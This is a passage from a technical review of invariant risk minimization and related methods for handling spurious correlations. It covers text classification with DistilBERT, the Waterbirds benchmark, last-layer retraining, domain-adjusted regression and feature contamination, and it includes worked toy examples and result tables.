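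Träuble and colleagues undid much of the mixing with 100 labelled images, which they used to fit a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the true factors. The score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 under the strong correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 under the medium one. With 10,000 labels, the score under the strong correlation was still 0.15, about twice the level of the uncorrelated pairs of factors. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor worked better and often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the image pairs preserved the correlation.

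*Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no method can encode correlated factors into independent subspaces, even when every factor has a label. If one subspace encodes height exactly and another encodes foot length exactly, the subspaces share as much information as the factors do, which is about 0.74 bits for Gaussians with correlation 0.8. A penalty on shared information can therefore reach zero only by making at least one encoding less accurate. The paper instead penalises the information that the subspaces share *once the correlated factors are known*, which is zero for the correct representation.

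SplitJEPA's theorem also assumes uncorrelated blocks, but recovering the invariant block doesn't require this. Suppose $z_H$ and $z_L$ are correlated Gaussians and their correlation stays the same as the state drifts. The predictive step then returns some invertible linear function of $z$, and the invariant pairs still force $r_H$ to ignore $z_L$. So $r_H$ is an invertible linear function of $z_H$, as IRM requires. The correlation changes only the second block, which becomes the part of $z_L$ that $z_H$ doesn't predict. This extension is calculated from the model and isn't in the paper. The method does need pairs in which the background changes while the animal stays the same, and a dataset with few cows on beaches may contain hardly any.

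## Text in which one word carries both signal and shortcut

An actor's name in a film review can be real evidence about the film and also a shortcut, if that actor happens to appear mostly in the positive reviews of one dataset. Deleting the name to remove the shortcut also removes the evidence, whereas the cow and the grass in a photograph occupy different pixels.

A toy example, which is new here and not from a paper, shows the difficulty. There are two equally common labels, and the only input is one bit. Half the time the bit copies a stable signal, which matches the label 75% of the time in every environment. The other half of the time it copies a shortcut, which is wrong with probability $p$. The bit is therefore right with probability

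$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0.75 + \tfrac12(1-p) = 0.875 - \tfrac{p}{2},$$

which is 82.5% at $p = 0.1$, 77.5% at $p = 0.2$ and 42.5% at $p = 0.9$.

If the training environments have $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$, the bit violates IRM's constraint. A representation of one bit can only keep the bit or ignore it, so the only exactly invariant representation is a constant, which has 50% accuracy. Keeping the bit would still beat 50% as long as $p$ is below 0.75. Half of the bit's content is stable, but no function of the bit alone can separate it from the rest.

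If other words reveal which source the bit copied, a classifier can use the bit when it copied the signal and guess when it copied the shortcut. This classifier is right 62.5% of the time in every environment, although using the bit every time is more accurate when $p$ is below 0.5.

IRMv1 doesn't find a gradual compromise either. Code the bit and the label as $\pm1$ and predict $a$ times the bit under squared error. The total loss over the two training environments is

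$$2 - 2.4a + 2a^2 + \lambda\big(8a^2(a-0.6)^2 + 0.02a^2\big).$$

As $\lambda$ passes 100, the best $a$ drops abruptly from about 0.6 to about 0.004, which is too small to matter once a text contains other evidence.

### Added words, hidden causes and selection

Paul Grunenwald, Benoît Crabbé, Guillaume Wisniewski and Pirmin Lemberger test IRMv1 on real text in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. They use DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters pretrained on English text. DistilBERT produces a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the average of these vectors is a list $z$ of 768 numbers. They freeze DistilBERT and train only a linear classifier on $z$, with either ERM or IRMv1.

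For two classes, the classifier's score is $\theta^\top z$. If a shortcut moves $z$ in some direction, the classifier can ignore the shortcut only if its weights $\theta$ are orthogonal to that direction. This constraint reduces accuracy only a little unless useful signal lies in the same direction.

The three tasks are to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an AG News article covers, and whether an IMDB plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance. Grunenwald and colleagues create shortcuts in three ways:

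- *Label-generated features.* The label determines an extra word. In the plot descriptions, either "pine" or "ash" appears before every "the", "of" and similar word. It matches the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. The researchers also corrupt 20% of the training labels, so that the real text doesn't dominate.
- *Confounding.* A hidden variable influences both the label and the extra word. The word misreports the hidden variable 1% and 10% of the time in training, and always in the test.
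- *Selection bias.* The text stays as it is, but the researchers choose which examples to include. Long romances and short thrillers make up 70% and 90% of the two training environments, and the test contains only short romances and long thrillers.

These are the test accuracies, with ERM first and IRMv1 second:

| Shortcut | Amazon reviews | AG News | IMDB plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
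| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection bias | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRMv1 scores higher in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On held-out text from the training distribution, where the shortcut still works, it scores 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. The IMDB result also depends on equal class proportions in every environment, because the genre causes the words rather than the words causing the genre.

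When Grunenwald and colleagues made the shortcut equally strong in both training environments, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. Even a small difference in its strength helped, and test accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew.

The results also depend on label noise. With label-generated words on AG News, ERM's test accuracy was 80.7% without label noise and 30.9% with 25% noise, while IRMv1's was 73.3% without noise and 80.5% with it. Without noise, the article nearly determines its topic, so this is close to the case of fully informative features, and ERM gains little from using the extra word.

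Those noise figures come from the search in which Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda = 100$ by its accuracy in the test environment, which makes the results somewhat optimistic, as with the coloured digits in 2019. They also conclude from the search that every version of IRM consistently beat ERM, but in their own figures for confounding, ERM beat IRMv1 on all three datasets, at every noise level and every $\lambda$ they tried. On AG News with 20% noise and $\lambda = 100$, for example, ERM had 81.4% and IRMv1 had 77.0%, whereas in the main experiment ERM had 24.4% and IRMv1 had 69.9%. Perhaps the confounder in the search was milder, but they don't explain the reversal, so the confounding row is the least reliable of the three in the table.

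### Gender and profession

The second set of experiments uses a correlation that already exists in the data. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. Each task pairs a mostly male profession with a mostly female one. Grunenwald and colleagues resample the biographies so that gender matches the profession's majority in 99% of one training environment, 80% of the other and none of the test set. They also flip a quarter of the training labels and raise $\lambda$ to 1,000.

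Across ten pairs of professions, mean test accuracy rises from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRMv1. ERM does worst when the two professions are similar, as measured by the distance between their average DistilBERT vectors. On the five closest pairs, ERM averages 28.3% and IRMv1 averages 72.3%. On the five most distant pairs, the averages are 58.4% and 85.3%. There is plenty of evidence besides gender to distinguish a DJ from a nurse, and IRMv1 reaches 91.7% on that pair.

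For attorney and paralegal, the closest pair, IRMv1 raises accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. Their biographies probably share so much vocabulary that little evidence remains once the classifier stops using gender, as with the toy bit, where the invariant option is a guess. The classifier may also still use some gender information, since its accuracy is below 50%.

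### Actor names

A neutral word like "pine" has no obvious connection with thrillers, but DistilBERT's pretraining text included actors' names in sentences about films, awards and reviews. The experiments with names use ActorCorr, a dataset that Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens built from IMDB reviews for *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025). Their program finds people's names in a review, estimates each person's gender from the first name, turns the review into a template and inserts a chosen actor's name.

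Grunenwald and colleagues make such a replacement in 5% of the training reviews. The name Morgan Freeman stands for a positive review and Adam Sandler for a negative one. The name matches the label every time in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. Each test review appears in three versions: unmodified, with the matching name, and with the misleading name.

| | ERM | IRMv1, $\lambda = 10$ | IRMv1, $\lambda = 100$ |
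|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all versions pooled | 73.9% | 74.5% | 70.4% |
| Unmodified reviews | 75.9% | not reported | 71.6% |
| Name agrees with label | 87.0% | not reported | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | not reported | 67.1% |
| Mean drop from a misleading name | 18.6 points | 14.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Drop in negative reviews | 22.1 points | 17.9 points | 14.8 points |
| Drop in positive reviews | 15.1 points | 11.4 points | −5.1 points |

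With $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 is slightly less sensitive to the names than ERM and has about the same pooled accuracy. With $\lambda = 100$, a misleading name does much less damage on average, but accuracy on unmodified reviews, which contain no inserted name, falls by 4.3 points. So the penalty has made the classifier worse at recognising ordinary sentiment, perhaps because the names and real expressions of opinion move $z$ in overlapping directions. A strong penalty can also make training worse in general, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

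Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading names are. Based on the figures in the table, IRMv1 with $\lambda = 100$ does better than ERM only when more than about 31% of reviews have a misleading name, assuming the rest are unmodified.

The mean drop of 4.9 points also understates the classifier's sensitivity, because it averages a drop of 14.8 points when Freeman is inserted in a negative review with a *rise* of 5.1 when Sandler is inserted in a positive one. Both names push the prediction towards "positive", whereas under ERM they push in opposite directions. The penalty has thus removed much of the difference between the names but left an effect that they share. IRM penalises shortcuts whose strength varies between environments, and the mere presence of a name may escape this penalty because names are equally frequent in both classes and both environments. Grunenwald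 and colleagues suggest that unequal associations of the two names in DistilBERT may cause the asymmetry. No penalty weight they tried neutralised both names; at $\lambda = 75$ the drop is almost exactly zero in positive reviews but still 12.4 points in negative ones.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how often the names occur. When 25% of training reviews contain replacements, $\lambda = 50$ cuts the mean drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points and raises pooled accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8%. When 10% contain them, the most accurate setting is again $\lambda = 10$. Across the study, useful values range from 10 to 1,000. As with coloured digits, nobody has a rule for setting $\lambda$ without data that resemble the test.

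### A frozen encoder and constructed environments

Freezing DistilBERT makes the comparison between ERM and IRMv1 fair, because both fit weights to the same 768 numbers. But it doesn't show whether IRM can learn a better representation. If DistilBERT has mixed Sandler's name with negative sentiment, a linear classifier can only keep or discard the mixture along each direction. Fine-tuning the whole model might separate the two by using context, as in the toy example. It might also make the model flexible enough to satisfy the penalty on the training data without generalising, as can happen in the nonlinear Gaussian construction.

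The environments are also artificial, because in each experiment the researchers knew the shortcut and varied its strength while trying to keep everything else fixed. Natural sources of text differ in style, topic and vocabulary at once. Grunenwald and colleagues cite Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), who found little benefit from IRM when they treated natural genres as environments, and more when they built environments around a known bias. Earlier language results in the WILDS benchmark were also mixed. The 2026 experiments therefore show that IRMv1 can suppress a known shortcut, given suitable environments, but not that it will find unknown shortcuts in ordinary text.

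### Invariance within a group of environments

A word can also be a real cause of the label and still change its effect. "Sick" might be praise in one online community and a complaint in another. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, argue that IRM is too strict in such cases. They extend the linear model with one cause and one effect:

$$Y = X_1 + c_e X_2 + \epsilon, \qquad X_3 = Y + \text{noise},$$

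where $X_1$, $X_2$ and $\epsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$ and $c_e$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the environment. IRM keeps only $X_1$ and has error $2\sigma^2$. If one applies IRM only to environments with the same $c_e$, then $X_2$ is invariant within the group, and the error falls to $\sigma^2$. The effect $X_3$ still drops out, because the noise in $Y$ varies within the group.

However, using the wrong group raises the error to $5\sigma^2$, which happens if $c_e$ has the opposite sign in the test environment. Choosing a group by the expected sign of $c_e$ lowers the average error only if that expectation is right more than three times in four.

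Their method, P-IRM, changes which environments enter the IRM problem:

$$\min_{\Phi,w} \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_1} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to } w \text{ being optimal on } \Phi \text{ in every } e \in \mathcal{E}_2.$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_2$ contains the training environments that most resemble the expected test environment. In the *partitioning* version, $\mathcal{E}_1$ is the same set. In the *conditioning* version, $\mathcal{E}_1$ contains all the training environments, so all the training data are used, but only the environments in $\mathcal{E}_2$ must share an optimal classifier.

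This requires information about similarity, such as dates. The theory assumes an oracle that identifies environments where at most $\delta$ feature weights differ from those of a reference environment. It also assumes one environment in which the partially invariant features are sufficient, and enough varied environments within the group. The guarantee is weak because the lower bound on the probability of success has the form $(p/(p+1))^n$ for a group of $n$ environments, which falls as the group grows. With ten features, $\delta = 3$ and unstable weights that have twice as many possible values as the weight of interest, $p$ is 4. The bound is then 33% for five environments and 4% for 14, the smallest number that satisfies the theorem for a ten-dimensional input and a representation of rank 2. The true probability may be higher.

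In the language experiment, models label technical terms in computer science papers. They are trained on papers from 1980 to 2009 and tested on papers from 2010 to 2016. Accuracy is 79.5% for IRM, 80.0% for ERM and 81.2% for the conditioning version with a group from 1990 to 2009. With three random seeds and standard deviations of around one point, these differences could be due to chance.

House prices give a clearer result, with training on houses from 1910 to 1970 and testing on newer ones:

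| Method | Training decades | Mean squared error | Error in the worst decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1910–1970 | 0.475 | 1.037 |
| ERM | 1930–1970 | 0.431 | 0.963 |
| IRM | 1910–1970 | 0.522 | 1.129 |
| P-IRM, partitioning | 1930–1970 | 0.427 | 0.873 |

P-IRM improves a lot on IRM, but ERM also improves when the oldest houses are dropped. On the same four decades, P-IRM and ERM have almost equal average errors, and P-IRM has a lower error in the worst decade. Choraria and colleagues expect ERM to beat both IRM and P-IRM when the inputs are all causes of the label, and they recommend invariance when the inputs also include effects and confounders.

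### Over-invariance and DivIL

A classifier can also drop features that are stable. Suppose every negative review in training contains both "boring" and "dull". A model that only looks for "boring" loses nothing there, but it misses new reviews that contain only "dull". Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DivIL*, call this *over-invariance*. If $Z_c$ is the full set of invariant features, a subset $O_c$ is over-invariant when

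$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y\mid O_c] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[Y\mid Z_c] \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y\mid O_c] \ne \mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[Y\mid Z_c].$$

This definition does not involve an invariance penalty, and ERM could make the same mistake. Wang and colleagues argue that strong penalties make the mistake more likely because using fewer features is a safe way to avoid violations.

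The evidence is a simulation with eight invariant features whose standard deviations range from 0.1 to 5. Networks trained with IRMv1 and V-REx respond to some of these features more than others. But every feature has a mean of 10 or −10 depending on the label, so one with standard deviation 0.1 identifies the label practically without error, and a predictor can be accurate without using all eight equally. The simulation also has no ERM model for comparison, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the uneven use.

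DivIL adds a third term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{invariance}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

The contrastive term should pull together the representations of two altered copies of one input and push different inputs apart, which encourages the network to retain more detail about each example. The published formula has the wrong sign and would separate the copies. For text, the network produces the two copies by processing the same sentence twice, with different parts randomly switched off each time. The method also sets a fixed share of the coordinates to zero before computing this term.

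In the main language test, a GPT-2 model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It trains on about 8,000 pairs based on image captions (SNLI). The tests use other captions and two sets of 1,000 pairs from different genres (MNLI):

| Test pairs | ERM | IRM | DivIL | DivIL without contrastive term | DivIL without invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
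| Captions | 77.7% | 77.7% | 79.3% | 77.6% | 78.8% |
| Other genres, first set | 54.4% | 55.0% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Other genres, second set | 54.7% | 55.5% | 59.2% | 56.6% | 57.1% |

The gain on the second set is the only large one. Wang and colleagues report the best result from many combinations of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. Their invariance term in this test is a loss that groups examples with the same label, not IRM's penalty. On coloured digits, adding the contrastive term to IRM raises test accuracy from 65.3% to 66.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

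The contrastive term rewards keeping any detail that two copies of a review share, whether stable or unstable, and the copies share the actor's name as well as the opinion. The term could therefore restore a shortcut that the penalty had removed. The balance also depends on two weights instead of one.

### Relearning the shortcut in a new environment

A more ambitious idea is to keep the variant features but learn afresh how to use them in each new environment. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show that this can work without any labels from that environment. Write $X_S$ for the stable features and $X_U$ for the unstable ones. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, makes three assumptions:

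- $Y \perp E \mid X_S$, which is the stronger form of IRM's condition.
- $X_S \perp X_U \mid Y, E$, so that within each class the two sets of features are independent.
- $X_S$ still carries some information about the label in the new environment.

The stable classifier first produces pseudo-labels $\hat Y$, drawn at random with the probabilities it assigns. Let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the pseudo-labels' accuracy on the two classes, which one can estimate without true labels if the classifier is calibrated. The second assumption means that $X_U$ is unrelated to the pseudo-labels' mistakes, so

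$$P(\hat Y=1\mid X_U) = (\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1)\,P(Y=1\mid X_U) + 1-\epsilon_0.$$

The method estimates the left side from unlabelled data, then solves for $P(Y=1\mid X_U)$, the probability that the label is 1 given the unstable feature in the new environment. It combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

In the coloured-digit test, shape is right 75% of the time and colour is right 10% of the time. The random pseudo-labels are right $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time. Among pictures whose colour suggests label 1, 40% get pseudo-label 1. The correction turns this into $(0.4 + 0.625 - 1)/0.25 = 0.1$, the correct probability of label 1 for these pictures. The classifier then predicts the opposite of what colour suggests and is right 90% of the time.

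Training has to supply both sets of features. It minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[R^e(f_S) + R^e(f^e_{\text{joint}})\Big] + \lambda_S\,P_{\text{stability}} + \lambda_C\,P_{\text{independence}},$$

where $f_S$ uses only the stable features, and $f^e_{\text{joint}}$ adds the unstable ones in a way specific to environment $e$. The stability penalty can be IRMv1's, so the method inherits IRM's difficulty in finding the stable features.

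On coloured digits, the method reaches 88.1% accuracy after adaptation, compared with about 70% before it and 89.9% for a model trained on labelled test data. In a simulation that violates the independence assumption, it reaches 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for IRM. On PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, accuracy on sketches is 65.6% for IRM, 69.7% for the new method before adaptation and 71.8% after. Eastwood and colleagues don't test the method on text.

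The toy bit could be an unstable feature in this scheme only if a separate stable feature provided the pseudo-labels. If the bit were the only input, the classifier could not adapt. With a stable word that is right 75% of the time and independent of the bit within each class, the adapted classifier would be right 82.5% of the time at $p = 0.1$ and 75% at $p = 0.9$.

### Shifts without a limit

Strict invariance has its best case when one knows nothing about the test environment. In the example from Choraria and colleagues, a rule $X_1 + bX_2$ has worst-case error

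$$(1+|b|)^2\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$$

over the two signs of $c_e$. This is smallest at $b = 0$, so IRM's choice to discard $X_2$ is optimal for the worst case, although it wastes information in both environments. For the effect $X_3$ the argument is stronger, since any nonzero weight on it allows an unlimited error under intervention, as in the original linear model.

Partial invariance gives up this protection to get lower error in environments that resemble the chosen group. Stable Feature Boosting keeps the protection only while the new environment stays the same. Suppose it has learned from unlabelled pictures that colour indicates the wrong label 90% of the time, and colour then starts to indicate the right label 90% of the time. Its accuracy is 10% until it adapts again, while the stable classifier's is still 75%. This kind of reversal is plausible when people choose their own inputs, as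 review writers do, because they can change the shortcut once they see how the classifier uses it.

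## Waterbirds and the features inside a trained network

The DistilBERT experiments trained only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder, so they left open whether a network that relies on a shortcut has learned the wrong features or has learned good features and weighted them badly. Much of the evidence on this question comes from Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of bird pictures.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training pictures fall into four groups:

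| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(The full set of counts comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, who attach them to the wrong groups. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, for whom the group of 56 is waterbirds on land.)

In the training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of each class. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports 1,199 pictures in the validation set and 5,794 in the test set. In the test set the background is independent of the bird, so a rule that uses only the background is right for half the pictures overall and for none in the two mismatched groups.

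The usual measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest of the four groups' accuracies. It has a simple connection to worst-case risk. If a new environment contains the groups in proportions $q_g$, the risk of a predictor $f$ is

$$\sum_g q_g R_g(f) \le \max_g R_g(f),$$

because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. The worst group therefore gives the worst case over all possible mixtures of the four groups. It says nothing about backgrounds that never occur in training, such as a city street.

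The bird alone determines the label, so the invariant features are fully informative. As with the ten-class coloured digits, a representation that also keeps the background therefore meets IRM's constraint in every mixture of the groups.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM. It reached 100% training accuracy in every group. On test data with the same group proportions as the training data, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. With a much stronger penalty on the size of the weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% in training and 21.3% in the test. This fits Lopez-Paz's account of shortcuts, since the network had memorised the exceptions and the penalty took away its capacity to do so.

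*Group DRO*, which minimises the highest loss of any group instead of the average loss, reached 84.6% with the same strong penalty. It needs a group label for every training picture.

### What the network encodes about bird and background

Kirichenko and colleagues took ResNet-50 models pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds. They also tested the models on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

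| Training pictures | Worst group, normal test pictures | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network encodes both the bird and the background, whichever one the label refers to. A model trained without any mismatched pictures still classifies 94% of the birds correctly when the background is removed. The result is similar when the label is the background and the bird is the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy is then 77.4% on normal pictures and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds.

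The model in the last row of the table was trained on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned that water goes with waterbirds. Real backgrounds still lowered its score by 20 points, about as much as they did for the model trained on the 95% version. A learned correlation, the usual explanation, is therefore not the only way a background can lower a model's score.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for a full picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. If the two contributions add up in the last layer, new weights in that layer could reduce one and keep the other.

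### Retraining the last layer

Their method, *deep feature reweighting*, does this in three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Fit a new linear layer by logistic regression on held-out data with equally many pictures from each group.

The third step uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and averages the weights from ten fits on different balanced subsets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they quote for group DRO. Average accuracy at the training proportions falls from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps predict the label at those proportions.

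The original classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to the features the network learned. With a larger weight penalty in the first step, the ERM model's worst-group accuracy was 24.1%, but a new last layer raised it to 88.0%.

To test how much of this the network learned from Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues compared different sources of features. They did the same for the hair-colour task on CelebA. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

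| Source of the features | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, new layer | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, new layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The dataset only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from pretraining on ImageNet. On CelebA, which has 162,770 training pictures, ERM learns good features from scratch. So the claim that ERM learns the right features despite a shortcut holds for CelebA, but Waterbirds is weaker evidence for it than it seems from the headline number.

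A small network trained from scratch on a five-class version of coloured digits had 0% worst-group accuracy when colour matched the class in every training picture. A new last layer raised that accuracy to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained on pictures without that correlation.

Retraining only the last layer can fall well short when the original network represents a feature weakly. ImageNet models tend to classify by texture when texture and shape disagree, and the standard ResNet-50 classifies by shape in 21.4% of such cases. Fitting a new last layer to pictures without their normal texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%.

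### Readable features and disentangled features

These results show that a linear function can extract information about the bird from the last hidden layer, which is a much weaker property than disentanglement. As in the earlier example of two rotated factors, the layer might hold only the sum and the difference of a bird feature and a background feature. Neither coordinate would be invariant, but a linear layer that adds them would cancel the background feature. Here the balanced data supply the labels needed to find that combination.

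The full representation also still contains information about the background. Retraining stops the predictor from using it but leaves the features unchanged, so a later layer fitted to unbalanced data could use the shortcut again.

Being able to read a feature from a network also doesn't prove that the network learned it for its task. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures made of two stacked halves. They trained a network only on the top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and then fitted a linear layer to predict what was in the bottom half. The linear layer told 7s from 9s with 92.5% accuracy and coats from dresses with 92.1%, although the network had never needed either distinction. For cars and trucks, which are harder to tell apart, accuracy was only 61.4%.

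Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) report in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that a retrained model can perform better on the worst group but still be susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Domain-adjusted regression

Kirichenko and colleagues had balanced data containing every group. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ask a similar question about entirely new environments. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ERM on photographs, drawings and other kinds of picture, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier, also using data from the test environment. The purpose of this method, which they call "cheating", is to measure the features.

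Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually close to that of a whole network trained with the same access. Features from pretraining alone did not reliably do as well, so fine-tuning with ERM had helped.

The practical problem is then to find good linear weights without cheating. IRM would discard any feature whose best weight differs between environments. *Domain-adjusted regression* (DARE) rescales the features first. With $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for the mean and covariance of the frozen features $x$ in environment $e$, it solves

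$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\; y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{softmax}\big(\beta^\top\Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e\big) = \tfrac1k\mathbf 1,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. The constraint means that an environment's average picture must get equal probabilities for all classes, so a shift in the average can't favour any of them. The problem is convex, unlike IRM's.

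Suppose the only feature is $x = s_e\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and predicts the label with slope 1. If $s_e$ is 1 in one environment and 3 in another, the best slopes on $x$ are 1 and $\tfrac13$, so IRM drops the feature. DARE divides $x$ by $s_e$, which makes both slopes 1. The scale in a new environment is unknown, so in practice DARE averages the training adjustments. If the true scale is $r$ times the assumed one, the squared error rises by $(r-1)^2$. Dropping the feature raises it by 1, so DARE does better when $r$ is below 2.

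The theory assumes that the label's relation to the underlying factors is the same in every environment and that each environment changes the features only through a linear map and a shift. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that DARE is then optimal against a worst-case environment, if changes in previously stable directions are limited. However, rescaling can't detect when a colour starts to indicate the opposite label, because the colour's mean and variance can stay unchanged.

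On Office-Home, a dataset of household objects in four visual styles, DARE scored about 3 points higher than ERM in every style. In one environment of another dataset, it scored almost 4 points lower. IRM also beat ERM in five of the six environments of the large DomainNet dataset when both used frozen features. But when ERM weighted each training environment in inverse proportion to its size, it came within 0.2 points of IRM in all six. IRM's improvement therefore probably came from giving the environments equal weight, not from its invariance penalty.

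### Background features that predict nothing

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe a failure that can occur without a shortcut. They started from CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures that handles unfamiliar pictures well. They trained a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to reproduce CLIP's representations on a narrower dataset. Then they fitted linear classifiers to the representations from both networks.

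The student matched CLIP on familiar kinds of images. On unfamiliar versions of ImageNet, it closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary models and CLIP, and it did even worse on wildlife photographs and DomainNet. If a spurious correlation in CLIP's representations were the cause, it should have hurt both teacher and student.

Their explanation, *feature contamination*, comes from a model in which the input is

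$$X = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} Y z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

The directions $m_j$ are orthogonal, and the label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. In training, every $z_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and is independent of the label. The core features determine the label, and the background features carry no information about it. A linear map could separate the core features from the background features exactly. In the test environment, the background values lie between $-1$ and 0.

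The network has one hidden layer of *ReLU* neurons, which output $\max(w^\top X, 0)$ and so are silent when $w^\top X$ is negative. Early in training, each of many neurons comes to respond mainly to one class. For a neuron that favours the positive class, gradient descent changes the weight on background feature $j$ in proportion to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf 1_{Y=+1} - \mathbf 1_{Y=-1})\,\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\,z_j\big].$$

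Suppose $z_j$ averages $\tfrac12$ and the classes are equally common. If the neuron were always active, the two classes would contribute $\tfrac14$ and $-\tfrac14$ and cancel. But it is inactive on negative examples, so only the $\tfrac14$ remains and the background weight grows. Neurons that favour the negative class also gain weight on the same background for the same reason.

Take one neuron of each type, with outputs $\max(Y + c, 0)$ and $\max(-Y + c, 0)$, where $c$ is the background's contribution. The network's score is the first minus the second. For a positive example it is 1.5 at $c = 0.5$, falls to 0.5 at $c = -0.5$, and is zero at $c = -1$, where both neurons are silent. The background never argued for either class, but it has switched off the neurons that carried the signal. (The two-neuron example is a simplification made for this report.)

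Zhang and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches zero while the loss in the test environment stays high. In a linear network, the background weights remain negligible. The theorem covers the loss but not the error rate, and the two can differ because a score that shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 raises the loss without changing the decision. The theorem also assumes a single hidden layer with fixed output weights.

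The evidence from deep networks is less direct. Neurons in the trained student networks respond to fewer classes than neurons in random networks, but they are less selective on unfamiliar pictures. When the researchers added red pixels unrelated to the label to a set of small photographs, the colours in visualisations of the learned features changed clearly.

### Whether the findings conflict

The two-neuron network reproduces both findings. When $c$ is between 0 and 1, as in training, the difference between the outputs always has the same sign as the label, so a linear last layer can recover the label perfectly. At $c = -1$, both outputs are zero for either label, so no new last layer can recover it. Last-layer retraining measures how well a linear function can recover the label on backgrounds like those seen in training, while feature contamination concerns what information about the label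 remains on backgrounds outside that range. Waterbirds only changes how often familiar backgrounds occur, so it can't expose this failure.

Researchers still disagree about how far ERM's features can be trusted. Kirichenko and colleagues locate the problem mainly in the last layer, while Zhang and colleagues think the hidden layers can fail too. They conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps the irrelevant features but makes them combine linearly, so that a linear layer can cancel them. The drop on Waterbirds from 92.9% to 53.9% without pretraining fits this conjecture, but it could also be due to having fewer than 5,000 pictures to learn from. Pretraining makes little difference on CelebA, which favours the second explanation.

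### Inferring environments from a biased model

Balanced groups and environment labels both require someone to record the background. In 2021, Creager and colleagues proposed *environment inference for invariant learning* (EIIL), which does not need this record. It trains an ordinary reference model, splits the training data into two parts so that this model violates the invariance condition as strongly as possible, and applies an invariant learner to those parts.

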